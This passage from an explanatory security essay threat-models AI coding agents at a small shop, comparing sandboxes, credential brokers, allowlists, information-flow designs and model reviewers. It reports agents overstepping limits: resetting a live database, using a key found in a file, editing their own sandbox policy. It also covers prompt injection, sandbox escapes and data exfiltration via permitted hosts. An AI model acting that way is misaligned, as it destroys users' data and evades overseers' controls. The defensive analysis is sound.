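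| Permissions on the cloud key | Yes, if the key can't change its own permissions | Yes, for that key | No, the shop relies on the cloud company's record |
| Broker | Yes, if the agent can't reach its settings | Only if no other available key can delete | Possibly, if it does little else |

Automatic acceptance has the same effect as the exemption in GCOS III. It exempts the agent's commands from the approval prompt, so security also depends on the model, even though nobody can examine the model completely.

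A check also needs to run at a level where it can detect the harm. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that rules about a browser agent's clicks and keystrokes make little sense, because a click means nothing by itself. The research system ceLLMate instead checks the messages the browser sends to websites, which show what the click would do. At the shop, a check on the database connection would detect the instructions to drop tables that result from `prisma migrate diff`, while a check on typed commands would not.

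### The failure test, layer by layer

The shop can find its trusted set in six steps:

1. State one security property.
2. List every layer that could affect it, including people, machines and settings.
3. Assume that one layer behaves as badly as its access allows while all the others work. Repeat this for each layer.
4. Record every layer that breaks the property alone.
5. Repeat the test for pairs of the remaining layers.
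6. Add whatever the recorded layers depend on, and test those dependencies too.

The exact wording of the property matters. The shop's original version was that nothing deletes live order data without a developer's approval. A developer who clicks "yes" without reading satisfies that wording, but the shop still loses the data. A better version for the test is that nothing deletes live order data unless a developer approved the deletion knowing what it would remove.

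Step 3 uses the same assumption that identifies a point of control, but applies it to software and settings as well as companies. The reason a layer fails doesn't matter here. The Air Force panel took a similar view in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972), where it adopted the term "malicious user" partly to avoid pointless arguments about whether somebody was a foreign agent or a disgruntled employee.

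Step 6 often adds the most names. The panel wanted proof that the tools used to build security software contained no "trap doors" (hidden ways around the controls), or an independent check of what those tools produced. It also warned that when the manufacturer maintains the software, as was already normal in 1972, the customer can't rule out a trap door in the next version. The shop has this problem with its harness vendor and would also have it with whoever supplies the broker.

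Unmitigated Risk's *Smaller, Provable, and on Hardware You Own and Operate*, a blog post whose author is building a related product, says that an operating system can separate programs because it runs underneath them, and that its owner used to control that layer as well. In the cloud, somebody else runs the layer underneath. If the shop puts its broker on a rented server, it must also trust the company that rents out the server. Using the cloud company that already hosts the database would at least avoid adding another company to trust.

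### Cut sets and adversary structures

Steps 4 and 5 produce what safety engineers call minimal cut sets. In fault-tree analysis, which traces an accident back to combinations of smaller failures, a minimal cut set is a combination that causes the accident and includes no unnecessary failures. If the cloud company can delete the database by itself, then {cloud company} is a minimal cut set. {Cloud company, vendor} also leads to deletion, but it isn't minimal because the vendor's failure isn't needed. Step 5 can therefore leave out the layers recorded in step 4.

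Many protocols for joint computation assumed that any of the parties might be dishonest, up to some number. The cryptographers Martin Hirt and Ueli Maurer replaced that number with an adversary structure, a list of the exact groups whose dishonesty the protocol has to withstand. A number would suit the shop badly, because "any two layers may fail" gives the cloud company the same weight as a customer who reports a bug.

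The two ideas fit together. If *L* is the set of layers, the shop's adversary structure contains every group that includes no complete minimal cut set:

$$\mathcal{Z}=\{S\subseteq L : C\not\subseteq S \text{ for every minimal cut set } C\}$$

So once the shop has its minimal cut sets, it also knows which combinations of failures it can survive.

### The orders database before and after a broker

At present, the cloud key is on the developer's machine, it permits deletion, and automatic acceptance is on. Suppose the shop moves the key to the broker. The agent then sends its database commands to the broker, which runs ordinary commands immediately but holds any that would delete data until another developer approves them on a phone.

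| Layer | Can break the property before | Can break it after |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Alone | With the approver |
| Vendor | Alone | With the approver |
| Model provider | Alone | With the approver |
| Developer's machine and whoever uses it | Alone | With the approver |
| Cloud company | Alone | Alone |
| Administrator of the cloud account | Alone | Alone |
| Broker | Not present | Alone |
| Approver | Not present | Only with one of the first four |

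With the broker in place, three of the eight layers can break the property alone. None of the other five can, but four of their ten possible pairs can, and all four include the approver. As long as the approver pays attention, the orders survive even if the model, the vendor, the provider and the developer's machine all fail at once.

The shop can estimate how much the change helps by assigning probabilities to the cut sets. **The numbers below are invented** to show the method.

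| Failure | Invented chance |
|---|---|
| Agent makes a mistake, or someone steers it, and it tries to delete the orders | 0.05 a year |
| Vendor causes a deletion attempt | 0.002 a year |
| Model provider causes a deletion attempt | 0.001 a year |
| Cloud company loses or deletes the database | 0.001 a year |
| Broker fails and allows a deletion | 0.002 a year |
| Approver passes a bad request | 0.1 for each request |

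When all the chances are small, the total is roughly the sum over the minimal cut sets. For a pair, the shop multiplies the two chances. Before the change, every cut set is a single layer:

$$R_{\text{before}}\approx 0.05+0.002+0.001+0.001=0.054$$

Afterwards, the cloud company and the broker can still fail alone, while the other three need the approver's mistake as well:

$$R_{\text{after}}\approx 0.001+0.002+0.1\times(0.05+0.002+0.001)=0.0083$$

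The risk falls from about one loss in 19 years to one in 120 years. These totals leave out the administrator, who contributes the same amount to both, and malware on the developer's machine. Addition slightly overstates the risk if the failures are independent (the exact figure before the change is 0.0538), but the error is trivial compared with the uncertainty in the inputs.

The approver's attention matters far more. If the approver passes a fraction *q* of bad requests, the risk is

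$$R(q)\approx 0.003+0.053\,q$$

If the approver lets through half of the dangerous commands (*q* = 0.5), the risk is about 0.03. The testers in Anthropic's approval experiment let through 86.4%, and at that rate the risk would be 0.049, so the broker would barely reduce it. If the approver passed everything, the risk would be 0.056, slightly higher than without the broker, because the broker can itself fail.

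Multiplying the chances also assumes that the approver's mistakes are independent of the agent's. That is reasonable for an honest mistake but doubtful for an attack. If the request includes an explanation that the model wrote, an attacker who steers the model can use it to persuade the approver. The approver would then be most likely to approve a bad request in the cases that matter most. This is another reason for the broker, which is the shop's own software, to describe what a command would do.

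The calculation also helps explain why a shop might never install a broker. Lampson argues in *Computer Security in the Real World* that security is expensive and a nuisance, so people judge from experience how little of it they can get away with. At a risk of 0.054 a year, 57% of shops would get through ten years without losing their orders, and they would conclude from experience that they had been careful enough.

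### When the harness shows the approval request

Phone approvals are inconvenient, and the developers already have the harness open all day, so it would be natural to let the harness display the broker's requests and send back their answers.

This would make the vendor a single point of failure again. A harmful update could send the broker a command to delete the orders table while the screen showed a request to widen a column. An approver who read the request carefully would still approve it and lose the data. The update could also skip the display and send the approval itself.

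With the invented numbers, the vendor moves from the pairs to the single layers:

$$R\approx 0.001+0.002+0.002+0.1\times(0.05+0.001)=0.0101$$

The total rises only from 0.0083 to 0.0101, because the vendor's assumed chance of failure is so small. But the shop has lost its protection against the vendor, and a more careful approver can't restore it. This is a good reason to keep the list of cut sets beside the total.

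Moving the approval request to a web page may not solve the problem, because if the page is open on the developer's machine, the harness may be able to control the browser through the same user account. The approval needs a screen that the vendor's software can't write to and a button it can't press. The broker in the example uses a phone for this reason, and the phone shouldn't run an app from the harness vendor.

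The broker also shouldn't rely on the harness to report that somebody approved a command. Unmitigated Risk describes a service for issuing security certificates in which one part checks the customer's device and reports the result to a second part, which repeats the check before signing anything. The shop's broker can similarly verify the approval for itself if the approver's phone signs a message that names the exact command. The harness could then carry the message without having to be trusted, because an altered message would fail the check. Lampson and colleagues use the same reasoning to leave the storage and delivery of signed messages out of the trusted computing base.

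Other pairs of layers can also fail together if they share a dependency. If the developer is also the approver and uses one laptop for both roles, a thief with the laptop controls both. If the approver logs in through a company email account, anyone who can reset that account's password can approve requests in the approver's name.

### When a model does the checking

The shop could let a second model, instead of a person, decide which deletions go ahead. It wouldn't get tired and would probably answer in seconds. But even if it missed only 1% of harmful requests, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once, by the earlier formula for repeated attempts. An attacker who learns from each refusal may need far fewer attempts.

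Christodorescu and colleagues add two objections that a better success rate wouldn't remove. Engineers can sometimes prove that a conventional program follows its rules in every case, but nobody can prove this of a language model. Attackers can also run automated searches for inputs that look harmless and still get past the model. The researchers compare this to a processor feature that stops the computer from running data as if it were a program. Programmers can build on that feature because it always works, and would struggle to do so if it only usually worked. The researchers consider provable defences built on a probabilistic component "challenging—perhaps impossible".

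Everything in the calculation fails with some probability, including the broker and the person, but the failures differ in kind. A database that rejects a deletion because the key lacks permission will reject the same request the hundredth time. When conventional software has a flaw, its makers can usually find the faulty line and correct it, whereas further training may make a model's mistake rarer without anyone knowing whether it is gone. So the doubts seem right to me about guarantees, but they are not a reason to leave models out of the defence.

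In fact, a second model can be quite valuable as an extra layer. Suppose it reviews deletion requests before the approver sees them, and misses 11%, as auto mode did in Anthropic's experiment. Suppose also that it does nothing against a hostile vendor or provider, who might be able to get around it. Then

$$R\approx 0.003+0.1\times(0.11\times0.05+0.003)\approx 0.0039$$

which is less than half of 0.0083. The gain shrinks if the approver relies on the reviewer and stops reading. If the approver then passed half of the bad requests, the risk would be 0.0073.

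Whether the reviewing model must be trusted depends on the authority the shop gives it. If the model can only refuse requests, the worst it can do is block legitimate work or stop adding protection, and the broker's and approver's checks still apply. It therefore stays outside the trusted set, as Lampson and colleagues' idea of fail-secure requires. If its approval replaces the approver's, it becomes part of the trusted set. Auto mode has this authority wherever it replaces a permission prompt.

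Christodorescu and colleagues also recommend giving such a system reliable facts from outside the model. SkillFence, one of their examples, corrects a voice assistant's misunderstandings by checking the user's browsing history and installed apps. At the shop, the broker could look up an address in a fixed list of live databases instead of asking a model whether the database is live. Such a lookup would have caught the wrong address in the Prisma accident.

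### Testing the list against past failures

A team can easily convince itself that its list is complete. Magpie's maintainers tested theirs against about 40 issues, code changes and scanner alerts from the project's history.

Magpie's threat model contains rules for sorting security reports. A report may show a real violation, or it may concern something that the maintainers have excluded or never promised. The maintainers ran the old items through a draft of these rules. If the draft would have dismissed a problem that the project had thought serious enough to fix, the draft was wrong. This happened three times:

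- The draft listed the tools for developing Magpie itself as unsupported. But the project had fixed a test program that followed links to files outside the sandbox.
- A disclaimer said that rules forbidding certain shell commands were only advisory. It was so broad that it also covered the rules on the harness's own file tools, which the harness does enforce.
- A disclaimer about limits on individual callers also covered the policy file that controls what may run outside the sandbox. The project had fixed a flaw that let the agent edit that file.

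The maintainers narrowed all three rules. A further review found two more that could have dismissed reports about protections Magpie does promise, one about the separation between different projects' containers and one about malicious packages that escape their confinement. After these changes, the rules no longer dismissed any problem the project had fixed.

They also have to repeat the test whenever someone proposes changing the rules. If the change would dismiss a problem the project has already fixed, they can resolve the conflict only by narrowing a claim. The strictness is justified because an exclusion that is too broad hides every future report of the same kind. Someone whose report the project rejected might also plant instructions for the agent to add such an exclusion.

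The shop has little history of its own, but it can borrow other companies' incidents:

| Incident | Cut set at the shop before the broker | Cut set after |
|---|---|---|
| Prisma resets a live database | Model | Model and approver |
| PocketOS's agent finds a key in a file | Model | Model, if such a key is still within reach |
| Amazon Q release tells the agent to delete cloud resources | Vendor | Vendor and approver |
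| Attackers publish their own version of LiteLLM | Router software | None, but the same attack on the broker's software would need no second failure |

In the earlier table, the model can break the property only with the approver's help. The PocketOS row shows that this is a mistake unless the broker has the only key that can delete the orders. The shop should add this condition to its threat model and search the developers' machines for other such keys. The LiteLLM row is a reason to apply the two-week wait to the broker's updates as well.

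A more active test is to switch off the defences one at a time. Zhao ran 80 attacks in eight categories against Aegis OS, and none succeeded. When any one component was switched off, attacks in the category it guards succeeded. This is good evidence that each component is necessary, but a compromised component can do more harm than a missing one. For example, Aegis OS has a proxy that holds the real keys and inserts them into outgoing requests. An attacker who took over the proxy could steal those keys. The experiment also didn't test two components failing at once.

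Both kinds of test can find an error in the list but can't prove that the list is complete. The Air Force panel made the same point about "tiger teams", groups that tested computers by trying to break into them. When such a team fails, nobody knows whether the system is secure or the team wasn't good enough. In 1972 this was still hypothetical, since every team the panel knew of had got in.

### Who covers the exclusions

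Following every dependency would eventually lead to the factory that made the processor, so the shop has to stop somewhere. Each stopping point is an exclusion, and the shop should be able to name someone who has promised to deal with a failure there. Some of Magpie's exclusions are better covered than others.

| Magpie's maintainers exclude or leave to others | Who has to deal with it | Is there a promise? |
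|---|---|---|
| Flaws in the harness's sandbox | Harness vendor | Each project has to check the vendor's terms |
| Model provider's handling of private text | Model provider | Yes, if the project signs the data contract that Magpie's maintainers require |
| Access tokens that are too broad or too old | Project that uses Magpie | Only if the project makes its own rules, since Magpie supplies no template |
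| Hostile harness or model provider | Nobody named | No |

A promise also has to cover the property the shop needs to protect. If the cloud company loses the database, a tested backup at another company is worth more to the shop than a refund.

Sometimes a layer's guarantees depend on the operator's own setup. Zhao's guarantees assume that the harness sends its commands and file changes through Aegis OS, which requires somebody to disable or intercept the harness's built-in tools. If nobody does this, the agent could bypass Aegis OS. The operator should record the setting in its threat model, name the administrator responsible, and check it after every harness update.

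If nobody has made a suitable promise, the shop should put the excluded layer back on the list and repeat the failure test. The vendor belongs on the list for now because nobody has promised the shop anything that would cover a hostile update.

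## Which layers can be removed from the trusted set, and at what cost?

The shop can run the harness inside an enclosure where a hostile update could reach little of value, without needing any commitment from its vendor. This removes the vendor from the trusted set for some properties but adds whoever supplies the enclosure. The other mechanisms also replace one trusted component with another, which is worthwhile only if the new component is easier to check or less likely to fail.

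| Mechanism | Who or what can leave the trusted set | What joins it |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox or virtual machine | The model, and the vendor if the harness runs inside, for files outside the enclosure | The sandbox software and the host's kernel |
| Credential broker | Everything that would otherwise have seen the key, for the key's secrecy | The broker and whoever configures it |
| Network allowlist | All unlisted hosts, for leaks of data | The firewall, the list's author and every listed host |
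| Planning kept apart from untrusted data | Whoever writes the text the agent reads, for the choice of actions | The program that runs the plan, the data labels and the rules |
| Pinned versions, signed or reproducible builds | Later releases, the download site or the build machine | The chosen version, the signing key, or the source code's reviewers |
| Attested router | The router company, for the content of requests | The hardware's maker and a small relay program |
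| Self-hosted model | The model provider and the router | The weights, the serving software and the shop's own administrators |

### Sandboxes and virtual machines

A container shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so code that takes over that kernel still has to break through another layer to reach the host. Terok, the environment by Vyskočil and colleagues, uses containers by default and offers small virtual machines as an experimental option. It runs the vendor's unmodified harness inside the container or virtual machine, which therefore also confines a hostile update to the harness. If the sandbox is part of the vendor's harness, the vendor stays in the trusted set.

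Version 2 of Cursor ran the agent's commands without asking the developer, because its built-in sandbox was supposed to contain any damage. *DuneSlide* (Ravia, 2026) describes two flaws that a team at the security company Cato Networks found in the sandbox, each rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity. Both flaws broke the boundary between the project folder, where the agent may write, and the rest of the developer's computer. Text planted in a web page or a connected tool could start an attack that ended with the attacker's commands running outside the sandbox.

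The researchers reported the flaws on 19 February. Four days later, Cursor rejected both reports because its threat model didn't cover misuse of MCP servers, the programs that connect agents to outside tools and data. This exclusion applied even to a standard connection to a well-known work tracker. The researchers then went to Cursor's security team, which reopened both reports, and version 3.0 fixed the flaws in April.

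Cursor's first reply excluded the flaws because of where the planted text came from, but a sandbox has to contain a harmful command whatever caused it. A company that connected its bug tracker to Cursor would have relied on the sandbox for a case Cursor had excluded. Before relying on a vendor's sandbox, a company should ask which sources of text the vendor's threat model covers.

Separate products have flaws too. The Hacker News' *Critical Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious Guest Code Read and Modify macOS* (2026) reports that code inside Docker's sandboxes could reach files on the host. Docker fixed the flaw before anyone reported an attack. The host can also be in danger when nothing escapes the sandbox. Pillar Security's *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* includes in the possible damage "everything the agent can write that the host later trusts". If the shop's agent edits a build script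 inside the sandbox and a developer later runs it outside, the script runs with the developer's full permissions.

A sandbox alone does not protect the orders database, because the agent needs a connection to it and can send a deletion over that connection.

### Credential brokers

The broker in the earlier calculation holds deletions until somebody approves them. Simpler brokers, like the vault in Terok, only keep the key secret, which they do by adding it to outgoing requests themselves. The model, the harness, the router and any package the agent installs never receive the key, so they can't leak it.

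Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (September 2026) tested Corvic Security Vault, a broker of this kind made by the company they work for, in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*. In two experiments, they gave sandboxed code access to one outside service, then searched for the key in the places where software usually stores keys. They also sent requests to services that return whatever they receive, and to unrelated services that might have been sent the key by mistake.

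All 16 checks came out as the researchers had predicted. A request to GitHub succeeded, and they did not find the key anywhere they looked. In the other experiment, a faulty setting made the vault put the key for an economic-data service in the wrong part of the request, so the service refused it. Nothing leaked, but the connection did not work until somebody corrected the setting.

Sixteen checks by the maker show that the vault works under ordinary conditions, but they provide little evidence of how it would withstand a determined attacker. Kenney and colleagues acknowledge omissions, including redirected requests, the separation between customers, and the powers of the vault's own administrators. These omissions matter because a broker such as this vault collects many keys in one place. In June 2024, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and applications, disclosed that someone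 had gained access to secrets stored there by its customers.

Kenney and colleagues also rated eight threats before and after adding the vault, on a scale that goes up to 25. In their judgement, the danger fell from 25 to 4 for a secret pasted into a prompt and from 25 to 12 for prompt injection, but only from 20 to 15 for a key with too many permissions. If the shop gave a simple broker its present key, the broker would add that key even to a request to delete the orders, so the shop should narrow the key's permissions first.

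### Network allowlists

If a firewall allows connections only to approved hosts, planted text can't make the agent send customers' addresses directly to an attacker's server.

The attacker may be able to collect the data from a permitted host instead. GitHub's *Under the hood* gives the example of an agent that hides secrets in public issues, pull requests (proposed code changes) or comments. The shop's agent needs GitHub to fetch code, and anyone can read a public comment there. Allowing a host on the list therefore means trusting both the host and everyone who can read what the agent might post there. Read-only access is safer, but a list of domain names alone can't enforce it.

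The filter can also fail. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reports that researchers got data past the allowlist of Vercel Sandbox, a widely used product for running code in isolation.

### What the restrictions cost

*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) measured how much less work agents complete under such limits. It tested 12 models, each with a harness, on 89 command-line tasks. In the open condition, the agent had administrator rights and unrestricted internet access. In the strictest condition, it had no administrator rights, could write to only a few folders, and could reach only 205 approved domains and the harness vendor's service.

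Every model solved fewer tasks and cost more to run, but by different amounts. Grok 4.5's success rate fell by 7.1 percentage points and its cost rose by 167.3%, while Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell by 18.3 points and its cost rose by 21.4%. Both models have successors, so the general pattern is more useful than the ranking.

Part of the loss was unavoidable because seven tasks required something the rules forbade. On the other 82, average success fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. The agents rarely gave up early. Most of the extra failures ran out of time, and most of the rest ended with a wrong answer. On two tasks examined more closely, nearly all the added cost came from agents working around blocks, for instance by compiling a tool from source because they couldn't download it. On one of these tasks, the agent succeeded as often as before, but the typical run cost almost three times as much.

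The loss could also be predicted from whether the benchmark's own solution still worked under the restrictions. On the 50 tasks where it did, the agents' success rate hardly changed (73.8% to 71.8%), but on the 32 tasks that needed a different solution, it fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. Before restricting its agent, the shop can run its usual build and tests under the same restrictions and add any legitimate tools that are missing.

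Davidovich and colleagues measured only the drawbacks of the restrictions, not how many attacks they stop. The restrictions also left most files readable, so an agent could still have found a key in a forgotten file, as PocketOS's agent did.

### GitHub Agentic Workflows, layer by layer

GitHub Agentic Workflows combines most of these mechanisms. It runs coding agents unattended inside GitHub Actions, the company's service for automated jobs, for tasks such as correcting documentation or writing tests. GitHub's *Security Architecture* assumes that an attacker may control the agent completely, and it divides the defences into three layers.

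| Layer | What it contains | What it assumes | What it can't prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substrate | A virtual machine, its kernel, the container software, and three privileged containers | Sound hardware, and no exploitable flaw in these parts | Misuse of connections that the design permits |
| Configuration | Files that say which parts run, how they connect and which keys they get, and the compiler that checks those files | Correct files and suitably narrow keys | Misuse, over time, of a permitted connection |
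| Planning | Separate stages, with rules for what may pass between them | Correct rules, and that the other two layers hold | An escape from a container, or a key with too many permissions |

Two of the three privileged containers are credential brokers, one holding the keys for the model provider and the other the keys for outside tools. The third is the firewall, which enforces an allowlist. GitHub warns that code already running beside the agent may be able to send requests through the model broker, so the broker protects its keys from theft more reliably than from misuse.

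The planning layer holds back everything that the agent wants to change:

1. The agent works with read-only access to GitHub and puts its proposed changes in a buffer.
2. When the agent has finished, fixed filters discard types of change that the workflow's author didn't allow, enforce limits such as three pull requests per run, and remove secrets and unwanted links.
3. A second model, in a separate job without write access, looks for leaked secrets and malicious code. If it finds any, the workflow stops.
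4. Other jobs, each with a narrow permission, carry out the changes that remain.

The second model can only block changes, so the limit of three pull requests holds even if the model is wrong about everything. But no fixed filter recognises all malicious code, and when the second model misses some, the remaining protection is whoever reviews the pull request.

GitHub acknowledges that if the substrate fails, the guarantees above it may fail too. An agent that broke out of its container could probably take the keys from the two brokers and get around the firewall. Write permissions belong to later jobs, so the agent shouldn't gain them directly, but it could already have sent private code anywhere on the internet.

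GitHub's account gives no attack rates, but it describes a compromise that keeps the agents useful. Many coding agents break in an ordinary container because they rely on the host's compilers and other tools. The design therefore gives the agent mostly read-only access to the host's files. This saves the operator from rebuilding the tools inside the container but exposes more of the machine.

The shop could use the same staging for its database. The agent would work on a test copy and propose a change, a filter would accept only commands that widen a column, and a separate job with the cloud key would run them. This arrangement would have prevented the July accident with Prisma, because the agent would have had no write access to the live database.

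### Keeping untrusted text out of the plan

The staging limits what a steered agent can do. CaMeL, a design published by Debenedetti and colleagues in 2025, tries to stop outside text from steering the agent at all. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends it, describes how it works. The design resembles Brauchler's pair of models, but adds an interpreter and data labels. At the shop, a repair would go like this:

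1. A planning model sees only the developer's request. It writes a short program that reads the bug report, finds the length the notes need, and widens the column to fit.
2. An interpreter, an ordinary program, runs the plan line by line.
3. A second model without tools reads the bug report and returns the length.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its origin and with who may read it. Before each action, it checks the labels against rules that somebody wrote in advance.

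The labels are needed because a wrong value can also do harm, for example by directing a message to the wrong address. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, the benchmark of planted instructions that LACUNA's designers also used, with comparable task performance. Davidovich and colleagues describe the same result less favourably, as a drop of several points in task success and 2.8 times as many tokens.

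*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that lets the planning model decide one step at a time. FIDES stores untrusted results in variables that the planner can pass along without reading. If the planner needs information about the contents, a separate model can answer in a restricted form, such as yes or no. An attacker can still make that answer wrong, but can hardly fit an instruction into it.

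Without any checks, an ordinary agent fell for 152 attacks in the AgentDojo test. FIDES fell for 21 with its rules switched off and none with them on. The rules also blocked legitimate work, as the share of tasks completed when nobody was attacking shows:

| Type of task | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent, with rules | FIDES, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
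| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

A simple average gives 84% for the unprotected agent and 50% for FIDES. These figures are for GPT-4o, an old model that often confused the variables, and FIDES did better with a reasoning model. But *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) found a large gap in a later comparison. With only the agent's built-in defence, 83.7% of tasks succeeded, compared with 62.5% under rules based on where each piece of data came from and 33.2% under FIDES's rules. Both sets of rules kept attacks below 1%.

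*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) shows that, because labels spread through a model, a rule requiring trusted input before sending an email would block every email an ordinary agent tries to send after reading untrusted text. Designs like CaMeL avoid this by keeping untrusted text away from the planner. The corresponding guarantee is that changing the untrusted data cannot change any value the system still labels as trusted.

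Coding is a difficult case for these designs. Many of the banking tasks that FIDES blocked asked the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, and many bug fixes require the same. Christodorescu and colleagues note that both designs assume tools with a clear meaning. A function that widens a column has a clear meaning, but a shell can do almost anything, so a rule about "running a command" does little to separate safe actions from dangerous ones. Planning ahead is also harder when the agent can't know what it will find. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), plans for operating a computer needed about 41 tool calls on average, compared with 5 for AgentDojo tasks.

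Researchers disagree somewhat about how much of the lost usefulness is permanent. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which applies CaMeL to groups of agents, predicts that the loss will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) finds that rearranging the agents and their tools can recover only some of it. Recovering the rest would require safe ways to relabel untrusted data as trusted, which means relying on whoever or whatever approves the relabelling.

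Even a perfect separation would leave some of the shop's suppliers in the trusted set. Costa and colleagues assume an honest model, but a hostile provider or router could return a harmful plan.

### Pinned versions and reproducible builds

When the shop pins its harness to one version, it no longer has to trust the vendor's future releases. It still has to trust the version it chose, and it misses security fixes until somebody updates the pin. A pin works best when it records a fingerprint of the file's exact contents, because an attacker who takes over a project may be able to publish different contents under an old version number. GitHub's compiler pins the ready-made steps in a workflow this way.

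A signature lets the shop stop trusting its download site, but the shop then has to trust the signing key and the system that uses it, which failed in the October attack on LiteLLM.

A reproducible build could have exposed that kind of attack if the harmful code entered during the build. The supplier publishes the source code and exact build instructions, so that anyone who follows them gets an identical file. A customer can compare that file with the supplier's and no longer has to trust the supplier's build machine. But if the attacker changed the source code, the files would still match. Somebody therefore still has to read the code, which is a lot of work for a harness with frequent releases. The customer also still has to trust the compiler.

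### Attested routers

*The Proxy Knows Too Much*, published in June 2026, describes AEGIS (unrelated to Aegis OS), a router design that keeps the code short enough to read. The relay that handles requests runs in an enclave, a part of the computer that even its owner can't read or alter. Accounts and billing stay outside the enclave.

The shop would install a small program beside its harness. Before each session, the program requests an attestation from the enclave, which is a hardware-signed statement of which code is running. It compares the code's fingerprint with that of the published source and sends nothing if they differ. If they match, it encrypts the request and sends it to the enclave, which forwards the contents unchanged to a provider on a fixed list. A public log records every version of the code, so the router company can't secretly give one customer a different version.

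In tests, the design blocked command rewriting, package swapping, attacks that wait for a trigger, and theft of secrets, all of which succeeded against an ordinary router. It added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a small request. The same relay without an enclave added 3.7, so the enclave accounted for 2.0 milliseconds, too little to notice beside a model call of about a second. A 4-megabyte request took 183 milliseconds longer. Unlike the signing scheme by Luo and colleagues, this design doesn't need the model provider's help.

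The relay is 851 lines long. To see whether customers could check it, the researchers planted ten faults and asked two coding agents to find them. Claude Code found all ten and Codex found eight. That is encouraging, but faults planted for a test are probably easier to find than those an attacker has worked to hide.

The shop would have to trust the enclave's maker (Amazon, in the prototype), the relay and the tools used to build it, the shop's own checking program, and the authorities that vouch for the provider's web address. Flaws in the hardware could break the isolation. The router company still sees the size and timing of each encrypted piece, from which an observer can sometimes reconstruct the text of an answer. The design also assumes that the provider is honest. Some companies offer attestation for the model's own servers too, but their customers can use only the models those companies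 host.

### Self-hosted models

If the shop runs an open-weight model on its own machines, no provider or router can read its requests, alter the answers or close its account. But the shop must trust the software that runs the model and the weights themselves, and nobody can rule out hidden behaviour in the weights. Its administrators also take over the provider's work, including urgent security fixes.

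Vyskočil and colleagues point out that many leading models can't be self-hosted, though they consider open models a good alternative for many programming tasks. In tests by Davidovich and colleagues, open-weight models accounted for most of the additional timeouts under restrictions, but they also ran in a different harness, which may be why.

The shop could move only part of the work. A small local model could remove customers' addresses from the error log and leave the repair to a stronger hosted model, although a fixed rule would remove the addresses more reliably.

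### Does approving every step defeat the purpose?

Requiring a developer to approve every command could in principle replace several of these mechanisms, but Vyskočil and colleagues argue that this "would erase all advantages of the agentic mode". An agent is useful because it compiles the code, reads the error, corrects itself and tries again without waiting. If a person has to confirm each step, the agent's only advantage over a chatbot is that it types the commands itself. They also expect most developers to end up allowing everything, which fits the approval rates among Claude Code's users.

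The argument against approving individual steps is convincing, but it doesn't rule out approving the result. Terok itself relies on the developer to review and approve the agent's separate copy. The agent can still work alone, and the developer makes one meaningful decision instead of fifty routine ones.

Reviewing the result takes time too, and Vyskočil and colleagues cite a study in which agents' contributions increased the human effort needed for proper code review. Review also works only where the agent's changes can wait for it. Code can stay in a separate copy for a week, but a command on a live database takes effect at once, so the shop has to set up a test copy or a buffer to hold such changes. For a one-line column change, all this preparation may take longer than the repair, but it is worthwhile if the agent makes such changes every week.

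### What always stays trusted

With all of these mechanisms in place, the shop would still depend on four parties.

**The hardware and kernel, or whoever hosts them.** Every check runs on some machine, and whoever controls the layer underneath can change the result. For some purposes, an enclave replaces trust in the machine's owner with trust in the enclave's maker. The cloud company that stores the orders database must be trusted with or without an enclave.

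**Whoever issues credentials** has to stay in the trusted set. GitHub's design receives keys from outside, and the planning layer can't correct a key that permits too much. At the shop, an administrator who issues one more broad key for an urgent job can undo the protection provided by both the broker and the sandbox.

**The policy's author** decides which hosts the agent may contact, which data counts as untrusted and which commands pass the filter. These decisions are difficult because they depend on the task. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an agent that needs write permission to comment on an issue but not to summarise it afterwards. A person can't write a new policy for each request, and if a model does it, the model is back in the trusted set.

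A team can do without an **approver** if its filter accepts only harmless changes. Otherwise, how much protection the arrangement gives depends on how attentive the approver is.
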